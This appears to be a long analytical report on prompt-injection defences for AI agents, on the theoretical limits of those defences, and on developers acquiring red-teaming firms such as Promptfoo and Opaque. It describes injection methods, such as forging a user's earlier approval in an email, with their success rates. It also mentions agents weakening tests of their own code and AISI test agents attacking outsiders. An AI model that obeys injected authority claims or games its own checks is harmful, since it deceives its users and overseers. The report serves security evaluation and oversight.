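Experiments can show that a particular defence fails, but not that every possible defence must. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a general limit on one type of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt x a score f(x) for how badly the model would behave in response. A prompt is safe if its score is below some threshold τ. The wrapper D turns the prompt x into D(x), and the theorem states that it can't have all three of these properties:

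- It is continuous, so similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, that the score changes smoothly, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one therefore reaches a boundary where the score is exactly τ. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and because its output can't jump, it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged. A complete wrapper's output would always score below τ, so the wrapper isn't complete. Bhatt and colleagues have checked the full proof by computer.

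A simple example shows how little this basic result rules out. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. A wrapper could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace any larger number x with 1 − x. This wrapper is continuous, preserves utility, and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only at 0.5, a borderline case that a slightly stricter threshold would make harmless.

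Bhatt and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, compared with how much the wrapper can lower it. They report that this condition held in two of the three models they tested. The theorem doesn't guarantee this steepness, so it should be measured for each system.

Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so there is no gradual path from one to another. The researchers partly address this with a separate result for finite sets of prompts. They show that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. This is a mild restriction, since a good defence should discard an attacker's instructions.

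The theorem doesn't cover most of the defences in use. A detector that blocks messages scoring above a threshold isn't continuous, because its output jumps at that threshold. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on its output and human review. CaMeL falls outside the theorem too, because it controls tool calls instead of rewriting prompts. The detectors that Nasr's team defeated failed because they couldn't distinguish a malicious office memo from a real one, not because of the theorem.

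### When a true claim and a false one look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases a broader argument on that difficulty. It starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and under what conditions it may be shared. The paper applies the same five questions to an agent's actions and describes prompt injection as supplying a false answer to one of them.

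The stranger's email to the office manager misrepresents the conditions by claiming that she has approved sending the contract. If she had, sending it would be right.

In the proof, two situations look identical to the agent even after it has made every available check. The manager approved the request in the first, and an attacker forged the approval in the second. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must carry out the request with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability q. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one always increases the other.

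This argument makes fewer assumptions than the trilemma, and it covers every kind of defence, including CaMeL. Limits on tools are still subject to the trade-off, but they let a company choose to accept more wrongly refused requests. The argument also applies to a human clerk who has the same information, so it doesn't show that AI agents are unusually gullible.

Whether such pairs of situations exist depends on what the agent can check, and the theorem doesn't prove that they always do. If the assistant can look up the manager's approval in a system that strangers can't write to, it can tell the genuine request from the forged one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity and asking the user. They think a fully autonomous agent will always face some claims it can't verify, but this is a prediction about how people will use agents, not part of the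 proof. The theorem also doesn't establish how common forged requests are.

Attackers can exploit unverified claims very effectively. In one set of experiments, an AI attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for tasks that involved reading. The attacker succeeded if the assistant sent any email, even one confirming receipt of a document. Ordinary emails claiming authority worked 0.67% of the time, but with up to 45 attempts per scenario and feedback on each, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

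Training can make this problem worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Meta SecAlign and the ordinary Llama model it was based on a set of emails that falsely claimed authority to get a reply. The user had not authorised any replies, but the ordinary model sent one 54.0% of the time and Meta SecAlign 88.2%. Both models resisted all the cruder injections in another set. Meta SecAlign had apparently learned to recognise the form of an attack without learning to judge whether a request was authorised. It is an older model, trained on simple examples, so the result may not apply to the latest models from OpenAI or Google.

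Clearer permissions greatly reduced unauthorised emails in another experiment, which involved no attacker. A colleague's message made two requests. The user had authorised the first but not the second, which was to email someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that any outside email needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

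## Why model developers buy security firms

Attackers adapt, so a company that sells agents needs a steady supply of new attacks to test them with. Its customers need to run tests too, because each customer gives the agent different tools and instructions. A model developer can build the testing tools itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, or buy a firm that already makes them. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo. In October Anthropic made a deal with Opaque Systems, which produces evidence of how agents ran rather than attacking them.

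### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications systematically. They write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they soon found security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. By the time of the deal with OpenAI, the company had 23 staff. More than 350,000 developers had used its tool, and 130,000 were using it each month.

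The founders also say that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on Promptfoo. That is a wide reach for a firm of its size. But one team can download a free tool without the rest of the company knowing, so the figure doesn't show how many of these companies require a Promptfoo test before they approve an agent.

OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run agents. Frontier would test agents automatically for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, tool misuse and breaches of company policy. Developers would get the results while still building the agent, and the platform would keep records for auditors and regulators.

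OpenAI did not disclose the price it was paying for Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, including $18.4 million the previous July. The amount raised is a poor guide to the sale price.

Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, keep supporting a range of models and providers, and continue to provide service and support to existing customers. OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project. Neither announcement gives a duration for these promises or commits a specific number of staff to them. Both describe an agreement still subject to customary closing conditions, without giving a closing date.

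By August OpenAI was offering customers two ways to test their agents. Its developer page *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo as the open-source option. The page also offers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, to enterprise customers who need more coordination, review and reporting than a self-run tool can provide. This fits the plan from March, but the page doesn't state whether the managed service uses Promptfoo's code.

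Customers of the managed service may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authority to test. They may not use it to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI has good reason for these limits, since criminals would also like to use a service that finds weaknesses. But agents depend heavily on other people's code. If the office manager's assistant used an MCP server from another company, her employer could presumably use the service to test how the assistant reacts to a hostile tool description, but would need OpenAI's permission to look for flaws in the server itself.

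### Anthropic and Opaque Systems

Opaque grew out of a research project started at the University of California, Berkeley, about ten years ago. Its technology let companies run AI on sensitive data, using hardware to keep the data private even during processing. The firm later moved into verification, building systems that let organisations check for themselves how AI agents behave, according to Tătaru (2026) in *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*. In February 2026 Opaque announced it had raised $24 million at a valuation of $300 million.

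Opaque's approach relies on confidential computing, which generally works like this:

1. The processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, the outsider knows which code is running without having to trust the computer's owner.

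The signed statement is called an attestation. Opaque extended the idea to agents, so that a company could get cryptographic proof that an agent's data and actions had stayed within approved policies. One of its open-source projects, TRACE, is a standard for this kind of evidence. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Opaque and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), the standard is meant to help prove that agents handle an organisation's sensitive data as its policy requires.

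For the email assistant, evidence like this could prove that the approved version of the software ran, that it applied the approved list of recipients, and that the cloud provider couldn't read the supplier contract, but not that the manager wanted the contract sent. If her company allows the assistant to email any known supplier, and an injection makes it send one supplier's contract to another, the evidence would correctly show that the assistant followed the policy. Finding that weakness requires an attack test like those Promptfoo runs. Opaque's technology is more useful for proving that a limit on the agent was in force.

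News reports describe Anthropic's deal with Opaque Systems differently. Tătaru reports that Anthropic agreed to buy the company for an undisclosed price, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, also calls the deal an acquisition. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) describes Anthropic as absorbing Opaque's technology and teams. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reports that Anthropic is taking in the team while Opaque moves to close its business.

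These accounts are compatible if Anthropic bought the company mainly for its engineers and technology. The deal looks much more like that than like buying a business to run, though its legal form remains unclear. OpenAI, by contrast, promised to keep Promptfoo's product going.

Opaque's customers in May included ServiceNow, Accenture, Encore Capital Group and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic therefore gains control of technology it was already using. If the business closes, the other three companies will have to find a new supplier unless Anthropic takes over their contracts.

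In an earlier account of its research, Anthropic said it wanted confidential computing to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and to prove that users' sensitive data stays private. Neither reason depends on testing agents. LeMagIT reports that Anthropic now also expects Opaque's technology to make agents' work more secure.

Developers may also buy security firms because they are competing for a small group of specialists. Raluca Ada Popa, who co-founded Opaque and was its president until December 2024, now leads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind, according to Tătaru.

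### Other buyers and their interests

In March 2025, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion. That purchase is far larger than either of these deals, but it has less to do with testing agents. Security vendors have also bought firms whose work is closer to Promptfoo's. The table compares the purchases.

| Buyer | Firm | What the firm is known for | What the buyer sells |
|---|---|---|---|
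| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Attacking agents and AI applications to find weaknesses | Models and agents |
| Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Proving which software ran and under what policy | Models and agents |
| Google | Wiz | Finding weaknesses in companies' cloud systems | Models, agents and cloud computing |
| Check Point | Lakera | Testing AI applications and screening them for attacks | Security products |
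| Snyk | Invariant Labs | Finding and blocking attacks on agents and their tools | Tools that find flaws in software |

Wiz looks for problems such as exposed storage and excessive permissions, which matter for agents too. But Google's main conflict of interest here comes from its cloud business, and would exist even if Google had never trained a model. Wiz examines systems that run on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's, so customers might worry that it will favor Google's cloud.

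Check Point and Snyk bought their firms in 2025. Both gain when customers believe that agents are in danger and that a security product will protect them. Check Point's report that detections of indirect injection rose fivefold, for example, also helps to sell its detectors. Neither company competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to supply the models that most agents run on, so neither gains when one of those models passes a test. A customer should therefore look most carefully at a security vendor's claims about how big the threat is and how well its own filters work, and at a model developer's claims about its own models and agents.

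An acquired product may continue or be shut down, as two purchases outside security show. OpenAI promised in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that Statsig, which makes tools for testing changes to software products, would keep operating independently and serving its customers from Seattle. Mendral made an agent that diagnoses failures in automated software tests. When its team joined Anthropic, Alba and Luzzardi announced in *The Mendral team is joining Anthropic* that they were closing the hosted product and helping each customer with the transition. A company that depends on a small security firm can't assume that the firm's product will survive a sale, even if the buyer values the technology.

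### The case for integration

The simplest argument for these deals is that OpenAI and Anthropic lose business if customers don't trust their agents. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who argues that companies already insist on red teaming before an agent can access their live systems. A vendor that can't show that it controls its agents will face slower sales and closer scrutiny, and Ashley expects the gap to close "through acquisition" or "through lost deals".

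This gives a developer a strong reason to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Webster and D'Angelo's experience with large companies supports Ashley's account of the demand, though they had a testing product to sell. The incentive works best when customers can tell a hard test from an easy one, because a purchasing department that only wants to see a completed report would reward both equally.

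Ownership could also give testers more access. Promptfoo, like any outside tool, is mostly limited to what an agent writes and which tools it calls. Webster and D'Angelo say that OpenAI will give them access to research on the model and on the systems that run it. That access could be valuable, because Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often where a model's internal activations showed more confusion about roles.

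A test with access to similar signals might show that the email assistant was close to treating the stranger's paragraph as the manager's words, even in a run where it sent nothing. Testers could then need many fewer runs to find a rare failure. But neither company's announcement promises this use of the access.

Faster repair is a better-supported reason for buying a security firm. OpenAI's models became much harder to fool once the company trained them against its own automated attackers, such as GPT-Red, and an outside firm couldn't have retrained the models itself.

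OpenAI was using this method to protect its Atlas browser in December 2025, three months before it announced the Promptfoo deal. The results therefore support putting attackers and model trainers in the same company, but they don't show that OpenAI needed to buy a firm to do so. Promptfoo might still contribute attacks based on problems its users meet in their own applications, which OpenAI's researchers may not think to simulate.

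Some quick repairs don't depend on who owns the testing tool. According to a company profile by Sacra, Promptfoo gives customers a report that suggests a fix for each weakness, and it can comment on proposed code changes before developers accept them. It can also turn successful attacks into rules that block similar text or tool calls while the agent is running. These features can work with any company's model.

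Only the developer can retrain the model. Retraining protects even customers who never run a test, and it may stop variations of an attack that a blocking rule would miss. But a developer can also respond quickly to outsiders if it chooses to. Google took no more than four days to fix the flaw that Aikido, a firm it does not own, demonstrated in Google's Gemini CLI repository.

Built-in tests could reach companies that would never install a separate tool, and could be more thorough for users who keep the default settings. Promptfoo, for example, leaves tracing off by default, so users can't properly check an agent's tool calls unless they know to turn it on. Frontier both runs and tests the agent, which should make it easier to collect traces automatically.

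OpenAI has promised that testing will be a "native part" of Frontier, which is weaker than a promise that tests will run by default. A busy team may ignore a feature that it has to start by hand. The managed service doesn't guarantee default testing either, since OpenAI describes it as available to enterprise customers that need it. Even if Frontier did test agents by default, that wouldn't cover agents that companies build elsewhere.

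Anthropic has a similar opportunity with MCP. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it was buying Stainless, which makes tools for generating MCP servers and other software that connects agents to services. Hundreds of companies use these tools, so Anthropic could add safer settings to the servers that the tools generate. However, it presented the purchase as a way to extend what agents can reach, and a security gain is so far only a possibility.

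The last argument is that a small company will struggle to pay for maintaining a free tool for hundreds of thousands of developers, especially when its investors eventually expect a return. OpenAI can treat that work as part of the cost of selling agents. Webster and D'Angelo say the deal brings them more resources, but the benefit to the open-source tool will depend on how many people keep working on it once the team also has to serve Frontier.

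OpenAI was still directing developers to Promptfoo's public code in August, so the promise to keep the tool open had held for at least five months. Promptfoo's users will need longer to judge whether its support for rival models stays as good as its support for OpenAI's.

Opaque's open-source work faces a different risk because the company is closing. TRACE is partly protected, since the Linux Foundation and other backers can continue the project without Opaque. An Opaque press release lists several more open-source projects, including Confidential MCP and a toolkit for governing agents. Anyone can keep using the published code, but security tools also need people to fix their flaws, and Opaque's engineers are moving to Anthropic.

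## The case against developers owning the tools that test them

The main objection to OpenAI owning Promptfoo is that OpenAI sells models and agents that Promptfoo's users test, so it gains when those products pass. It could benefit without falsifying any results, by putting less work into the tests that are hardest for its own products. OpenAI has so far kept its promise to leave Promptfoo's code open, but that does not answer this objection.

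Most of the published criticism comes from blogs and newsletters. The most direct is Brightmoor's *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026). Brightmoor argues that before OpenAI bought the testing tool, a company could say that an independent tool had found no serious weakness in its OpenAI-based agent. Now the company has to admit that OpenAI owns the tool. Brightmoor accepts that the tool may work exactly as before and that its engineers may be free from interference. But an auditor is independent because it has no stake in the outcome, so the company can no longer call the test independent "regardless of what the engineers do in practice".

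Brightmoor is right about the claim, but such results were never fully independent. A team that tests its own email assistant usually wants to launch it, so the team also benefits if the assistant passes. TinyFish, which makes web agents, adds in its newsletter that one of Promptfoo's investors already made a model that the tool could test, though it doesn't name the investor.

The conflict of interest also depends on whose model the agent uses. OpenAI gains if an agent built on its own model passes, but it might prefer an agent built on Claude to fail. A pass for the Claude agent would therefore be more believable than a pass for the OpenAI one.

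### Influence without false results

TinyFish argues that whoever owns a testing tool influences which failures people think are worth looking for. Commercial incentives can change this gradually, without anyone acting in bad faith. An owner has at least four ways to exert this influence:

- It decides which attacks to add and when. If GPT-Red finds a new injection that works on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can retrain them before it gives the attack to Promptfoo's users, or never release it.
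- It writes the grading instructions and picks the default grader. Slightly more forgiving instructions would turn some failures into passes.
- It decides which findings to publish.
- It may see how rivals' models respond to attacks, if those responses pass through its servers.

If Promptfoo stopped developing attacks that forge a manager's approval, an email assistant vulnerable to them could pass every test, even though every test was graded correctly.

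This kind of bias is hard to prove because most of these choices can have an innocent explanation. For example, security teams often keep a flaw private until they have fixed it, and a change to the grading instructions may correct a real mistake.

### Evidence from auditing

TinyFish compares the deal to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also sold it other services, which made up more than half of the fees Enron paid. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen approved misleading accounts. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. TinyFish points out that AI testing has no equivalent body.

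People remember Enron because it went so badly, so it can't show how often a conflict of interest changes a verdict. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Plants there had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 473 plants to either this system or a reformed one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the reform, plants no longer chose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

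Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers assigned plants at random, so this is strong evidence that testers' incentives affect their results. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the reform also introduced random assignment and repeat measurements.

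The comparison with Promptfoo is weaker in two ways. A factory in Gujarat wanted a false pass, whereas the office manager's company would lose its supplier contracts if the test missed a weakness. An auditor could also invent a reading in private, while a company that uses Promptfoo can read the agent's responses and repeat the test. The closest match to a Gujarat factory is a company that needs a clean report for a regulator or customer and picks a tool likely to provide one. That company would have the same incentive even if OpenAI had never bought Promptfoo.

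Andersen risked losing Enron's fees if it was too strict, whereas OpenAI owns Promptfoo outright and sells some of the products Promptfoo tests, which is arguably a more direct conflict. OpenAI has a reason to want honest tests, because it needs customers to trust its agents. But Andersen's business also depended on its reputation, and that didn't prevent the failure at Enron.

### Where Promptfoo sends its data

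Whether an owner can see rivals' data depends on how the tool works. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, as it stood on 27 October 2026, explains that customers always run the agent under test themselves. Where Promptfoo generates the attacks and grades the responses depends on the set-up:

| Set-up | What generates the attacks and grades the responses |
|---|---|
| No OpenAI key or ChatGPT login | Promptfoo's hosted servers |
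| ChatGPT login through Codex | OpenAI's models, through the user's subscription |
| OpenAI key | OpenAI's models, through the user's own account |
| Another developer's model | That model, except where a test requires the hosted servers |
| On-premises enterprise version | Models that the customer hosts |

In the first set-up, the servers receive the user's email address and the description of the agent's purpose. For grading, they also receive each probe, the agent's response and the grading criteria. The first three set-ups send data to a service that OpenAI owns. Some tests need the hosted servers even when the user has a login or key.

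If the manager's company used the first set-up to test an assistant built on Claude, a business owned by OpenAI would receive a record of how Claude responded to each attack. There is no sign that OpenAI uses such records to compete with Anthropic. The records could still be valuable, because they would show which attacks work on a rival's model inside a real product.

Choosing another developer's model reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, and the tests that matter most for agents are among those that depend most on Promptfoo's owner. In the ordinary version, the indirect-injection plugin requires hosted inference, so Promptfoo's servers run the model that writes the attacks. Promptfoo marks its tests for MCP attacks, memory poisoning, data theft and coding agents as having the same requirement. Two of its three default strategies also need the hosted servers. At least one of them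 rewrites attacks after reading the agent's replies, so the servers presumably receive those replies even when the customer uses a different grader.

In one test, the tool's owner also controls the evidence. Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* requires an account with Promptfoo's cloud service, whose server writes the hostile web page and records any data the agent leaks. A customer should run this test only with invented data, and could keep its own log of the agent's network traffic to check the result.

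Users can replace the default grader, even with a model on their own computer, but Promptfoo's instructions are inconsistent. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* says the `redteam.provider` setting changes only the grader, while the main configuration guide says it also changes the model that writes the attacks. A customer that wants to avoid OpenAI's models should therefore check which model did each job. Promptfoo also limits the number of probes users of the open-source tool can run, even if they supply their own models, so its owner influences how much testing they do.

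In its main guide, Promptfoo also recommends the default OpenAI model and warns that developers such as Anthropic may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test cases. This advice is practical and may predate the deal, but it now benefits Promptfoo's owner.

An OpenAI subsidiary appears to run the hosted servers. A privacy notice from Promptfoo (2026), dated 13 March, names Promptfoo, Inc. as the company behind the services. Three days later, Promptfoo announced in its code repository that it had joined OpenAI. The notice allows Promptfoo to share consumers' personal information with the rest of its corporate group, but it doesn't cover data that Promptfoo processes for business customers, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's model teams may see the probes and responses from a company's tests. A business should have its contract specify this.

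Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* could also mislead customers. A copy from May says that the Promptfoo team has no access to users' requests to models or the responses. That fits ordinary comparisons of models, which run on the user's computer, but not red teaming with hosted grading.

The on-premises version solves most of these data problems, since it can run without any outside connection and sends nothing to Promptfoo. But Promptfoo still decides which attacks and grading instructions that version includes.

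### What the safeguards protect

The strongest reply to the critics is that Promptfoo's code is public. After the deal, Promptfoo confirmed that the code was still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. An outsider can compare the grading instructions in two versions and see whether they have become more lenient. Such comparisons make it hard to hide a change in the part of the tool that runs on users' computers, but they don't reveal changes on the hosted servers or attacks that OpenAI knows about and leaves out.

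The licence also protects users if OpenAI loses interest, because other developers can continue the project from a copy. Cankurt's *Promptfoo* (2026) reports 2,663 copies on GitHub by November, though developers often make such copies only to propose changes to the original. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* points out that a copy would not come with the project's 248 contributors or its large corporate users. A copy would also lack the hosted part of the tool, so its developers would have to rebuild the indirect-injection test.

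Customers run their own tests, so they can check the verdicts against their own logs. A simple software check of who receives outgoing mail protects the manager's company from a biased grader better than public code does. But that check can't reveal a weakness that no probe tried to exploit.

Competition gives OpenAI a reason to be fair. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using several developers' models may move to testing firms that no model developer owns. The risk of losing these customers would discourage obvious favouritism, such as dropping support for Claude. It would do much less to prevent a small bias. If Promptfoo missed slightly more failures in OpenAI's models than in others, a customer testing a single agent would see the missed failures as passes and have no other results to compare them with.

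Users who want to leave will also struggle to avoid conflicts of interest. Brightmoor recommends garak because, it says, no model developer owns it, but garak belongs to NVIDIA, which releases its own Nemotron models and sells chips to other developers. NVIDIA therefore has a stake in the results, though probably a smaller one in any single test than OpenAI has in a test of an OpenAI model.

TinyFish concedes that built-in tests would reach teams that now skip red teaming. A slightly biased tool that companies use may find more weaknesses than an independent one they ignore. This is a good reason to use the built-in tests, but it doesn't make their results independent.

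### Signs of bias since the deal

There is no published evidence that OpenAI has biased Promptfoo in its own favour. But nobody seems to have published a systematic check either, so small changes could have gone unnoticed, especially on the hosted servers.

Promptfoo has continued to support rival models. Cankurt lists releases this year that added Claude Opus 4.7, updated the connection to Anthropic's software for building agents, and improved support for Amazon's Bedrock platform. All came before version 0.121.13, which was released on 28 May according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The more recent October documentation uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its example of an alternative grader.

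The default grader is GPT-5, but OpenAI's purchase didn't cause that, since TinyFish reported the same default in the week OpenAI announced the deal. Using GPT-5 could still favour OpenAI's models, for example if it grades answers that resemble its own more leniently, but that bias would predate the deal.

The choice of tests doesn't show obvious favouritism. Promptfoo's list of plugins now includes a suite for coding agents, which appears to be newer than the January highlights in its *Release Notes*. One test in the suite checks whether an agent weakens the tests of its own code instead of fixing the fault. OpenAI would have had little reason to allow such a test if it wanted to protect Codex from scrutiny. However, the list doesn't show how hard each plugin's probes are.

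The clearest change is in what Promptfoo publishes. Before the deal, it regularly reported on named models. One article showed that GPT-4o followed an instruction in a Japanese document to give a false name for a capital city. Promptfoo also wrote about DeepSeek's censorship in January 2025 and assessed the safety of GPT-5.2 that December. In August 2026, its blog listed no posts after 12 March, four days before it joined OpenAI.

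The silence isn't good evidence of favouritism, since it extends to Google and Anthropic too. The staff may have been busy with Frontier or published their work elsewhere. Even so, the public seems to have lost an outside source of findings about OpenAI's models.

### A test that would detect bias

Researchers could look for bias by putting the same agents through old and new versions of Promptfoo:

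1. They build copies of the email assistant on several models, some from OpenAI and some from rivals. Each copy has the same tools, instructions and invented inbox.
2. They generate probes with a version from before the deal, such as the one in *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026), released on 12 January, and with a current version. They run every probe on every agent and save the responses and tool calls.
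3. People who don't know which model produced each record decide whether it shows a failure, with the mail server's log to help them.
4. Several graders, including GPT-5 and models from other developers, judge the same records under both the old and the new grading instructions.
5. The researchers calculate how often each grader passed a record that people had marked as a failure.

Let m be the share of true failures that a grader wrongly passes. For each grader, the change in favour of OpenAI's models is then:

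(m for OpenAI, new − m for rivals, new) − (m for OpenAI, old − m for rivals, old)

Suppose graders missed 10% of failures for both groups under the old instructions, and miss 16% for OpenAI's models and 11% for rivals under the new ones. The increases are 6 and 1 percentage points, so the result is 5 points. Subtracting the rivals' increase matters because the new instructions might be more lenient towards every model for a good reason. Comparing GPT-5 with the other graders under the same instructions would separately test whether GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models regardless of who owns Promptfoo.

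The researchers should also compare how many true failures the old and new probes find. If the new probes find relatively fewer in OpenAI's models, OpenAI may have left out some effective attacks, or it may have trained its models on Promptfoo's probes, making them better at resisting those than other attacks. Adding an outside team's attacks, unseen by both OpenAI and Promptfoo, would show whether Promptfoo's results make OpenAI's models look safer than they are.

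The test would need about 700 true failures in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 15% one at the usual 5% significance level. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, that takes about 14,000 attempts per group. Also measuring a change between versions would generally take more, although having both versions grade the same records would reduce the number needed.

The hosted servers are a bigger obstacle. A copy of Promptfoo from January presumably still contacts today's servers for hosted tests, so it can't recreate the attacks and grades that the servers produced in January. Researchers could install the old copy and believe they had the version from before the deal, even though the servers, the part that matters most for indirect injection, were running new software.

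Customers who saved complete results before March could fill this gap, because those results include Promptfoo's probes, the agent's responses and the verdicts. They could send the same responses to the hosted grader again and compare the verdicts. Promptfoo's enterprise version has let users regrade saved results without rerunning the attacks since July 2025. A changed verdict wouldn't prove bias by itself, but a pattern of new passes mainly for OpenAI's models would be strong evidence of it. This comparison will become harder as customers delete their old results.

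## Who else can vouch for an agent's security

A company that doesn't want to depend on a testing tool OpenAI owns can look for evidence elsewhere. Governments, non-profits, commercial firms and universities all test agents, and individual researchers report flaws to developers for a reward. Separate ownership removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still take a developer's money, or need the developer's permission to study a model or publish the results. It may also lack the skill to find a serious weakness.

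| Evaluator | Owner | Who pays | Access | Freedom to publish | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | UK and US governments | Taxpayers | Early access has depended on developers' agreement | Have published unwelcome results | Strong, though AISI's test agents attacked outsiders in July |
| METR | Non-profit | Mainly donors | Very wide at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Anthropic can remove some evidence | Strong on dangerous behaviour by models, less focused on prompt injection |
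| Gray Swan | Private company | Customers, plus sponsors of its competitions | Models that developers supply or sell | Publishes success rates but few of the attacks | Strong on prompt injection |
| Academic researchers | Universities | Grants, sometimes from developers | Public products and open-weight models | Usually free to publish | Varies |
| Bug hunters | Themselves | The developer, for each flaw it accepts | Public products | Often have to wait for a fix | Varies |

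Most of these evaluators test models or standard products. A result from CAISI could help the office manager's company choose a model, but it wouldn't show whether her assistant, with its own tools and permissions, would send a supplier contract to a stranger. The company would probably have to hire a commercial firm to find that out.

### Gray Swan's ties to developers

Model developers had a large part in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Some sponsored the competition with AISI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta all helped to design the scenarios and had models in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues' paper on the results has 31 authors, 17 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

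The results were unflattering, since participants broke every model. The organisers also hid the models' names behind random labels that differed for each participant, so that people couldn't choose targets by reputation. Sponsors could more easily influence the scenarios. A developer that helps write a test knows roughly what it will contain, and could steer it away from a weakness the developer has already found. There is no sign that any developer did this.

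Outsiders can check only a small part of the results. Gray Swan published the test environment and 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. Gray Swan has good reason to keep the other attacks private, since many would work on products in use. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) adds that holding some attacks back from developers keeps the benchmark useful for later tests. AISI and CAISI can rerun the full benchmark themselves, which is a better safeguard than relying on Gray Swan's word alone.

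Gray Swan is also linked to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who co-founded Gray Swan and is a senior author of the competition paper. He chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, as Fortune (2025) reported. The OpenAI Foundation still named him as chair in September 2026, when it announced a new committee member. His current position at Gray Swan is less certain. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a 2025 conference biography, calls him Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and the competition paper listed him under Gray Swan in March 2026.

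Kolter therefore helped oversee OpenAI's safety while his own company was testing OpenAI's models. The conflict matters more now that Gray Swan publishes rankings, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on its new tracker. That result may well be accurate, and an Anthropic model did best in the competition, which is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan could easily reduce the doubt by stating beside each ranking which developers pay it and whether Kolter had any part in the test.

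Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in bad results, because it sells red-teaming tools and software that monitors agents in use. Dziemian's account of the competition ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. This interest works against any wish to please developers, but the two don't necessarily cancel out.

### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI sell no products, and both have published results that developers can't have welcomed, such as CAISI's hijacking of a Claude model and AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra.

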